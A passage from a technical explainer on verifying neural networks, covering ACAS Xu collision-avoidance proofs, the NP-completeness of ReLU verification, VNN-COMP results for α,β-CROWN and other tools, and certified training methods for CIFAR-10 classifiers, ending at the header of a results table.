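The counterexamples led to two responses. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already suggested the problem, and the plan was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed for 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after an earlier turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. In that case the property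 needed changing. Even with a reference table, people did not know exactly what they wanted until the verifier found an exception.

Katz and colleagues also tested one network's local robustness at five input points. The running time rose steeply with the radius. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

### Why the general problem is hard

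The same paper contains a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which works by turning 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three terms joined by "or", such as "a or b or not c". To solve it, one must determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A proposed choice is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

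To build the network, write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. For each clause, add up the three terms to get a sum s and compute

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The last layer adds up the results for all n clauses, so the output is n exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

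The proof still has a gap, because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to 0.5 would make every s equal to 1.5 and seem to satisfy any puzzle. The construction therefore needs an extra part that rejects such values. The one that Katz and colleagues print fails because it accepts 0.5, but the tent network works. From 0 to 1, p(x) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring p(x) = 0 for every variable leaves only true and false, and the theorem holds.

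The theorem concerns only the worst case. Its proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles, and does not show that a network trained to avoid collisions contains a hard puzzle. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Reluplex never nested more than 69 splits on average.

Two benchmarks from a yearly competition between verifiers show how much the difficulty of verification depends on a network's design. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two-level lattices, a family of networks whose special structure allows fast verification algorithms. It also describes ReluSplitter, a program that takes a network and a property and produces another network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. ReluSplitter turns ReLUs that had been fixed on or off into uncertain ones, and it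 works on the ACAS Xu networks, among others. As with the two arrangements of the tent network, the added difficulty comes entirely from how the network computes the function, though ReluSplitter does not show how much easier a given trained network could become.

ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark. In the 2025 contest, tools checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 questions in all. Each tool had 116 seconds per question so that the whole set would fit into six hours. In 2017, Reluplex took an hour and a half on average for the questions it finished.

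### From single answers to whole flights

Each of the ten properties concerns a single answer from a single network. In the third property, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet to the side. Even though the network gives the required answer, the aircraft come dangerously close if they are at the same altitude.

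The advice, repeated second after second, has to keep the aircraft apart. When the drone turns, its new position changes the networks' inputs, which may change the next advisory. Engineers call this a closed loop, and a proof about it has to include the movement of the aircraft. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to produce such a proof for the full range of speeds and positions the system was meant to handle.

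The analysis assumed conditions that favoured the networks: an intruder flying straight at constant speed, perfect sensors, and a drone that follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system has to cope with much more, but one that fails under these conditions cannot be safe in general.

Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. In the first attempt, positions went to the nearest cell of a 500-foot grid, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The networks then receive only a limited number of different inputs, and a computer can simply run them on each one.
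2. Divide all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into small groups. There were 1,267,200 groups.
3. For each group, work out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and run the networks to see which of those situations would really have produced the advisory that led to the near-collision.
4. Repeat this, second by second. If the trail dies out for every group, the rounded system is safe. If a trail leads back to a situation in which the intruder was still out of range, more than 60,760 feet away, there is a path from a normal start to a near-collision.

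The rounding changes the system, so Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks. They usually found a real counterexample within a minute.

In one encounter, the drone is slow and the intruder is fast. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but it is too late. In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder is coming up from behind and the drone is already moving out of its way, but the system orders a turn that takes the drone back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. The number that represents the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π at that moment, although its position has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

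They proved safety under narrower conditions. If the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system avoids every near-collision. The proof took about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another failure in the original networks.

Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in the earlier evaluation of the system. With both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, each batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the altitudes converging, the average was 0.07, so a single batch would most likely have contained none. None of the simulated failures involved a drone faster than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at more than twice that speed.

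This method works in large part because there are only five inputs. Rounding each input of an image classifier would still leave far too many combinations to run. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could make certification easier, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table without having to be stored as one. They say rounding usually reduces the controller's performance slightly. It is a design change made for the sake of proof, much like keeping interrupts off in seL4.

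Another change is to keep a conventional safeguard alongside the networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), by Damour and colleagues, proposes a hybrid of the networks and the table. Pagetti describes the table as a safety net for situations in which the networks do not reproduce it well. The proof then has to cover only the situations left to the networks. But the aircraft has to carry any part of the table used as a backup, so the hybrid saves less memory if the networks reproduce the table poorly.

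### Closed-loop proofs in 2026

Progress on closed loops has been slower than on single answers. Closed loops have a separate yearly contest, and in the latest round four tools worked on 12 systems, none with a controller of more than a thousand neurons (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The organisers reused the systems from 2025 because several were still open, and what the tools could prove or refute hardly changed.

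One of the systems is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks with 100 ReLUs each. In the test, the intruder starts about 130 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The pilot has some freedom in how hard to accelerate. With medium accelerations, the tools proved safety for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always picked the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, only the slowest descent remained safe. Each result took less than half a second.

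The proofs cover only four starting speeds and two fixed ways of flying, although the full requirement allows the pilot to choose a different acceleration every second. When the tools failed, the loop was often the reason, because the looseness in a verifier's bounds carries over from one step of the loop to the next, just as it does from layer to layer within a network. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools could not handle a cart that balances a pole and adjusts its movement fifty times a second.

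The contest also compared two controllers with the same architecture that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, a method meant to make it more robust. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second. Both controllers do the required task, so in this case training on sets made verification much easier with no loss that the test could detect.

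### What aviation regulators ask for

Proofs like these are only part of what an aircraft maker has to show. Committees of experts write aviation standards, and regulators can recognise a standard as an acceptable means of compliance. A maker can then get certified by showing that it followed the standard, as *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (2024) explains. The documentation has to include the assumptions, the techniques and the reasons for design decisions as well as the results.

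Under established standards for aircraft software, engineers are expected to state requirements and trace them to the code. That does not work for trained weights, since no single weight corresponds to a requirement. EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards, therefore set up a joint group to draft one for machine learning. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) applies the group's draft to ACAS Xu. It uses an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety objective to the evidence for it.

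The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also worked with companies on trial projects. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, the agency drew on two projects with Daedalean, a developer of visual landing and traffic-detection systems, when it drafted its first usable guidance for machine learning. The guidance covers what EASA calls Level 1 applications, its lowest level, in which the system assists a human. The second project dealt with explainability and with how to assess the safety of a larger system that contains a neural network. Formal proof is one kind of evidence for such an assessment. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which supplied networks for the 2025 contest, calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a trained network has no unintended functions.

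Bianco points out in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the FAA, the American regulator, approved ACAS X years ago, and describes the system as augmented by artificial intelligence. That does not mean the FAA approved the networks discussed here, which were an early prototype for compressing a table. Dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions, produced the original advice.

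### Was compression the mistake?

A critic could say that the engineers gave up a design they could inspect to save memory. That would put ACAS Xu under the second meaning of poor design, in which a provable alternative exists but does the job less well. But a table that does not fit on the aircraft is no use. The networks were also possible to verify, because their small size and few inputs allowed Bak and Tran to examine the complete system and find where it fails.

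It is also doubtful that the table itself was a provably safe design. Its developers aimed to make collisions less likely while avoiding unnecessary alerts, not to rule collisions out. Some of the failures may come from choices unrelated to neural networks. Bak and Tran suggest that the slow drone might escape if the system reacted at a greater distance, or if it could advise "do not turn" instead of leaving the drone free to manoeuvre. A network that copied the table exactly would still have the same range and the same five advisories.

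The jump in the direction input is easier to blame on the networks' designers. A table can treat −π and π as neighbours, but a network that receives the direction as a plain number gets two inputs that are far apart. Engineers can avoid the jump with a different representation. HorizontalCAS, a later, simplified system, used x and y coordinates.

Compressing the table looks defensible, but several decisions about how to do it look hard to defend. The engineers trained the networks to imitate the table, and other researchers checked afterwards whether the networks kept aircraft apart. Rounding the inputs, representing direction better and adding a conventional backup would all have made this easier to check, and the engineers could have done all three while still using neural networks. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is still unclear how much of the danger came from compression.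 Running the same backward search on the original table would show which of the near-collisions were already present in it.

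## Larger networks verified after training: methods and competition results

Reluplex often took hours on a network with 300 ReLUs, and an image classifier may have many thousands. Since 2020, researchers working on larger networks have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-CROWN"), combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. The tent network is large enough to show how both methods work.

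### Linear relaxation

Interval arithmetic gave only p(x) ≤ 1 for the tent network, p(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), because it bounds the two terms separately although both depend on the same x. Linear relaxation keeps x in the calculation by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that stays above or below it over the whole range.

An upper bound on p needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second, because the second one counts negatively:

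- For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. This line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range.
- ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least α(x − 0.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Putting the two together gives

p(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its highest value is at one end of the range. The line equals 3α at x = −1 and 1 − α at x = 1. A slope of α = 0 gives a bound of 1, no better than interval arithmetic, and a slope of 1 gives a bound of 3. The best choice is α = 0.25, where both ends equal 0.75. This proves p(x) ≤ 0.75, which is too weak to establish the required p(x) ≤ 0.6.

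In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing the ReLUs with lines layer by layer until it has a bound that depends only on the inputs. Each ReLU that could be either on or off has its own slope, so there may be thousands of slopes to choose.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No other choice of lines does better on the tent network. A line that stays above ReLU(x) from −1 to 1 is at least 0.75 at x = 0.5, and a line that stays below ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0 there. Any bound from two such lines is therefore at least 0.75 at that point, where p is actually 0.5.

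Many verifiers of the time relaxed each ReLU separately and used quick approximations to find the bounds. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether better bounds of the same kind would lead to much stronger proofs. They computed the best ones possible for classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The results were not much better than those of the quick methods, and a gap remained between the changes that verifiers could prove harmless and the changes that attacks could exploit.

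They suggested that this class of methods faces an inherent barrier. That sounds like one of the mathematical limits that no design can avoid, but it applies only to methods that relax each ReLU by itself. A verifier can get past it by considering several ReLUs together. In the tent network, the inputs of the two ReLUs always differ by 0.5, so their outputs never differ by more than that:

ReLU(x) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5

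Substituting this into the formula for p gives p(x) ≤ 0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5, so the requirement is proved. An inequality of this kind, called a cutting plane, holds for every real input but excludes impossible combinations of values that the separate lines allow. A large network has a vast number of groups of ReLUs, so a verifier must choose which ones to treat together.

### Branch and bound

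The other way past the barrier is to split the problem. If the verifier cuts the tent network's range at x = 0, it gets two easier cases:

- From −1 to 0, both ReLUs are off and p(x) = 0.
- From 0 to 1, the first ReLU is on and equals x exactly, so only the second needs a line. The bound is x − 2α(x − 0.5), and with α = 0.5 this is 0.5 for every x.

Both cases stay below 0.6, so one split completes the proof.

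Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier bounds each case, drops those whose bounds are good enough, and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases remain or when it finds a counterexample. For ReLU networks the method is complete, because in the worst case it checks every on/off combination. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls the trees of cases that arise in practice massive, and explains that verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow the growth.

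A verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a ReLU is on or off. Splitting inputs works well when a network has only a few, as in ACAS Xu. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on their ReLUs instead. But *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that splitting on a ReLU may not by itself improve the bounds.

The tent network shows why. Suppose the verifier splits on the second ReLU. In the case where that ReLU is off, it contributes exactly 0, which leaves p(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Between −1 and 1, this bound rises to 1, which is worse than the 0.75 from before the split. But it reaches 1 only at x = 1, which does not belong to this case, because the second ReLU is off only if x ≤ 0.5.

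The remedy is to build the condition into the bound. In this case 0.5 − x is never negative, so adding a positive multiple of it keeps the bound valid:

p(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(0.5 − x)

With β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 for every x, so the bound is the same as before. To tighten it, the verifier must also use the condition to update the first ReLU. If x is at most 0.5, the line above ReLU(x) can be lowered to (x + 1)/3, and with β = 1/3 the bound becomes 0.5.

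### How α,β-CROWN combines these methods

The α and β in the tool's name are the slopes and multipliers from the examples above. α,β-CROWN adjusts all of them together by gradient search, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every permitted value gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the bound may be loose but is still valid.

Much of α,β-CROWN's speed comes from graphics processors (GPUs). Computing the bounds takes mostly the same kinds of multiplications and additions as running the network, and a GPU can do them for many cases at once. Solving each case exactly with a general-purpose solver would give tighter bounds but take much longer, so α,β-CROWN uses one only for smaller networks.

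To reduce the number of cases, its developers have added cutting planes, some of which the tool infers from the branch-and-bound search. Since 2025 it can also discard part of a region before splitting it. In the tent network, the simple bound (x + 1)/2 is at most 0.6 whenever x ≤ 0.2, so only the range from 0.2 to 1 still needs a proof. The first ReLU is always on in that range, and the requirement follows without any split. The developers report in the 2025 contest report by Kaulen and colleagues that this technique more than halved the running time on one family of control problems.

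### The rules of VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop and first ran in 2020, according to its website. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of networks with properties to check and a time limit for each question. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The time limits within a benchmark normally total at most six hours. As a result, many questions get two minutes or less.

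A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for failing to answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, and several tools have given wrong answers. Speed earns no extra points. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and then add up the results. A benchmark with 12 questions therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

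The tool developers vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks supported by at least half of the developers go into the regular track, and the others go into an extended track with its own ranking. The developers therefore have some influence over how hard the regular track is.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports that the team behind α,β-CROWN won its fourth contest in a row in 2024. The team has won both contests since. In 2025 α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The 124 it left open were all about image classifiers.

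That is a success rate of 95%, but easy questions raise it. Two-fifths of the questions came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each (the numbers set during training, mostly weights). Some of the hardest benchmarks, including one on small transformers, were in the extended track and did not count.

By 2026 most of those benchmarks had moved into the regular track, which grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN again came first, this time among 13 tools. It settled 3,164 questions (1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples) and left 209 open. The number of open questions rose because the selected benchmarks were harder. On the 16 benchmarks that were in the regular track in both years, it fell from 124 to 94.

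Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions with no penalties for wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known methods with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its creators think may be new. An expert team with an AI assistant can now apparently build a leading verifier quickly, but this is not evidence of how much further these methods can go.

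Another newcomer, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a baseline and a teaching tool. It runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation with optimised slopes, and stops if that fails. SuperSimple proved 54 properties on the ACAS Xu networks, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN, and 161 on the sentence classifiers, compared with 418. Relaxation alone was nearly sufficient for a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple found 120 of the 121 proofs. The barrier that Salman and colleagues described is therefore real, but its effect varies greatly between networks.

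### Which networks became verifiable

The progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. Reluplex took an hour and a half on average for the questions it finished. In 2026, three tools answered every question within two minutes, and PyRAT took one or two seconds for many of them. The hardware also changed, so better algorithms do not explain all of the improvement.

The contest expanded to larger networks and other kinds of functions. By 2022 it included classifiers with millions of parameters and VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million. Vision transformers and an object detector followed in 2023. By 2024 it also included networks that predict settings for an electric power grid, whose physical constraints involve sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 power-grid questions in 2026.

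The table shows how many questions α,β-CROWN settled on some of the benchmarks. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 categories, respectively.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
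| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Small differences between years mean little, because the questions can change. For the sentence classifiers, for instance, the number of proofs fell from 433 in 2025 to 418 in 2026, although α,β-CROWN settled every question in both years.

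The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16 and left nearly two-fifths of the transformer questions open. This is partly because of how the questions were chosen. Some VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel change, while the transformer benchmark excludes images for which a simple relaxation already gave a proof or an attack found a counterexample. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

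Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions in 2026, but the contest offers no way to confirm them. The benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose a verifier that reports false results, because nearly all the known counterexamples were removed.

A tool can settle a question by finding a counterexample. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 36 of the 45 traffic-sign questions, all with counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the 45. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, and they use a function that jumps between two values.

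The range of properties has also grown. A new version of the contest's specification language, released in 2026, can express requirements that compare two networks or two runs of the same network. One example is monotonicity, which requires that the run with the larger input never produce the smaller output. A new benchmark contains 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples for all 50.

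### Where the methods stop in 2026

A question in the contest stays open when a tool cannot settle it in the time allowed, commonly 100 seconds for an image. Tools could settle some of these questions with more time, but the number of cases can double with each additional uncertain ReLU, so ten times as much computing may allow only a few more splits along each branch.

Much of the current research therefore tries to choose better splits. Splitting on the first ReLU of the tent network proved the requirement at once, while splitting on the second helped only after the verifier had updated its other bounds. A large network has thousands of candidates, and a bad choice doubles the work for almost no gain. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) is one of several recent papers on how to choose.

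Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, work on the choice of splits and also approach the problem from the other side. Relaxation shows how bad the network's output could be at most, and an attack shows how bad it actually gets on some real input. For the tent network, those two numbers are 0.75 and 0.5. A verifier can stop as soon as the requirement falls outside the gap between them. Because attacks can miss the worst input, Li and colleagues replace the attack with an optimisation problem that describes each ReLU exactly, by three conditions on its input z and output y:

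y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0

The last condition forces y to equal either 0 or z, as a real ReLU does. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this method came much closer to the true worst case than a standard attack did. Li and colleagues also report large speedups over verifiers that use a general-purpose solver for the on/off choices. They say the field still faces a trade-off between completeness and scale, and their test images are among the smallest in common use.

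Memory is another constraint. A verifier has to store bounds for the ReLUs in every case it is working on, and the GPU in the contest's machines has 24 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the verification of one network over several GPUs, using techniques developed to train very large language models. This makes room for larger networks but does not reduce the number of cases.

### Are these the networks that people use?

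A common criticism of the field is that researchers verify models that nobody uses. The benchmark creators' own descriptions in the 2026 report give it some support:

- **Vision transformers.** The creators cut the networks down to two and three layers and replaced one of the standard operations with another. The resulting models classify only about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many.
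- **Object detection.** The creators started from YOLOv2, a widely known detector, and replaced its main part with a much smaller network "for simplicity of verification". Its input images measure 52 by 52 pixels.
- **Database lookup.** The original system used a tree of networks in which the first one chose which network to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the creators trained a single larger network instead.

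The seL4 team also changed its design to make a proof possible, but people then ran the same kernel it had proved correct. The small transformers and the reduced detector are only substitutes for the models that people deploy, and proofs about them do not carry over to those models. The gap is even greater for language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

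Several of the benchmark networks were also trained to be robust. Training for the CIFAR-100 benchmark used a verifier's bounds, and the transformers, the object detector and the sentence classifiers were trained on adversarial examples. The contest results therefore overstate what verifiers can do with networks that were not trained for robustness.

Defenders of the field reply that safety-critical controllers don't need large networks. A controller often has only a few inputs, such as speeds, angles and distances. Besides ACAS Xu, the contest includes a stability proof for a simulated drone, whose network has 275 parameters, and safety certificates for nine control tasks, whose networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters each. Collins Aerospace contributed networks with at most 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. α,β-CROWN settled every question in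 these three benchmarks in 2026. The reply is convincing for such systems, and choosing a much larger network for one of them without a good reason would be bad design.

This argument is less convincing for systems that rely on vision. The object-detection benchmark's creators argue that detection is central to many safety-critical applications, and a car's camera delivers far more than five numbers. Even successful proofs may cover very little. In one benchmark for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 questions about whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

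A small verified network can also guard a larger one. One proposal, from the sentence-classifier benchmark, is to use verified classifiers to screen the input to a larger language system. One of the benchmark's classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only what happens after that step. Each verification question concerns the smallest box that contains the lists for various rewordings of a sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but not a new rewording that the language model places outside it. In 2026, 662 of the 1,080 boxes contained at least one point that the classifier got wrong.

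## CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to be easy to verify

Verifiers are usually applied to networks that were trained without verification in mind. Engineers can instead train networks so that their robustness is easy to prove. The task and often the architecture stay the same, so this is the most direct test of the claim that neural networks are hard to verify because of how people build them. Researchers have mostly run this test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

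### The tent network rewritten

The output of the tent network, p(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), never exceeds 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. Here is another network for the same function:

q(x) = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x))

At least one of the two inner ReLUs is always off, and together they return the distance from x to 0.5. The outer ReLU receives 0.5 minus that distance, which is x on the left of 0.5 and 1 − x on the right, and it turns negative values into 0. Between −1 and 1, the result is the same tent. (Above x = 1 the networks differ, because p drops below zero and q does not.)

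Interval arithmetic now goes as follows:

- x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
- 0.5 − x lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so ReLU(0.5 − x) lies in [0, 1.5].
- Subtracting both from 0.5 gives [−1.5, 0.5].
- The outer ReLU turns this into [0, 0.5].

The bounds are exact, so the method that failed to prove p(x) ≤ 0.6 for the first network proves the stronger p(x) ≤ 0.5 for the second, without linear relaxation or splitting. The first network's upper bound came from a combination of values that no x produces. The second network reaches its upper bound at x = 0.5, where both inner ReLUs are zero.

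The rewrite uses one more ReLU and one more layer, and it required a person who knew what the function looked like. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with millions of weights, so researchers have tried to train networks that are easy to verify.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example as it stands. For a classifier with two labels, the usual loss depends on the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the other label's score:

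loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

A picture of a cat with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13. If the margin is negative, the classifier gives the wrong answer and the loss is larger.

To make the classifier robust, training should use the smallest margin that any permitted change to the picture can produce. Finding that margin exactly means solving the verification problem, which takes far too long to do for every picture at every step. There are two substitutes:

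- An attack can search for a harmful change. If the worst it finds has a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.47. The true worst case may be higher, because attacks can miss things.
- Interval arithmetic can give a margin that no permitted change gets below. If that margin is −3, the loss is 3.05. The true worst case may be much lower, because the intervals are loose.

Training on attacks is called adversarial training, and training on bounds is called certified training. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues showed that interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses interval arithmetic, works well for certified training, although its bounds are among the loosest available.

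IBP takes little computation because each layer needs only the middle and half-width of every interval. The middle passes through the weighted sums like an ordinary input. The half-widths pass through the same sums with every weight made positive. If a neuron computes a − 2b, and a and b can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, its output can vary by 0.3 in either direction. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights to improve the bounds, just as it adjusts them to improve the answers.

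At the start of training, the weights are random and the intervals quickly become very wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised the perturbation radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the training images, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. In 2021, Shi and colleagues found better starting weights and made this phase much shorter.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

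Networks trained purely on interval bounds are easy to verify but make many mistakes on unaltered photographs. Adversarially trained networks make fewer mistakes, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Most later methods look for something in between:

- **CROWN-IBP** (2020) uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear relaxation for the final bound. It can move over to pure intervals as training goes on.
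- **SABR** (2023) runs an attack first and then computes intervals for a small box around the altered picture, instead of for the whole permitted region. A smaller box makes the intervals less loose.
- **MTL-IBP** (2024) takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval loss, the cat picture above gets a loss of 0.1 × 3.05 + 0.9 × 0.47, or about 0.73.

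The figure of 0.73 is a guess at the true worst case, which could lie between 0.47 and 3.05. The final proof does not depend on this guess, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. Researchers now run this check with complete verifiers based on branch and bound, which can prove many properties that intervals alone cannot.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher network. CC-Dist, from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), first trains the teacher on attacks. It then trains a student network on a mixture of attacks and bounds, and also rewards the student when the values that reach its last layer are close to those that reach the teacher's.

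Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the networks' answers instead. Their method, AD-Cert, trains the student to assign an altered picture the same probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original. If the teacher gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student's ideal margin is log 9, about 2.2, whereas the usual loss keeps pushing the margin up without limit.

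Accuracy is sensitive to how much weight training gives the bounds. Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. Standard accuracy rose as the weight fell, but certified accuracy rose only at first, then dropped sharply because the bounds had too little influence on training to keep the network verifiable.

### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

Training with linear relaxation consistently gave worse results than training with intervals, even though its tighter bounds bring the training loss closer to the true worst case. Jovanović and colleagues studied this paradox and, according to Melis and colleagues, attributed it to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

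A single ReLU can show such a discontinuity. Linear relaxation needs a line below the ReLU, and one common rule sets the line's slope from the range of inputs. The slope is 1 if the range reaches further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. For inputs from −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If a training step raises the upper end of the range to 1.01, the slope switches to 1 and the line falls to −1 at the left end. The bound has jumped by 1 although the network has hardly changed, while the interval bound has stayed at 0. Gradient descent follows small changes, so jumps like this send it in the wrong direction.

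Mao and colleagues later found that training on intervals also helps by changing the network so that interval bounds fit it more closely. Interval arithmetic does not account for cancellation, as in x + (−x), so the training favours weights whose effects add up over those whose effects cancel.

That makes a network easier to verify but restricts how it can use its weights. Mao and colleagues found that too much restriction worsens the tradeoff between standard and certified accuracy, which helps explain why recent methods combine interval bounds with attacks.

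The paradox concerns training, not the usefulness of tighter relaxations for checking a finished network. Tighter relaxations could also be useful for training if the search worked better. De Palma cites recent research suggesting that networks suited to tighter relaxations can represent more functions, as well as attempts to overcome the difficulty of training them. One attempt, by Balauca and colleagues (2025), smooths out the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights.

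### What the best classifiers achieve

The table compares several kinds of training at L∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255, which are about 0.8% and 3.1% of a colour value's full range. "Attacked" is the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly and that an attack program fails to turn into adversarial examples. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Standard (2/255) | Attacked (2/255) | Certified (2/255) | Standard (8/255) | Attacked (8/255) | Certified (8/255) |
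|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
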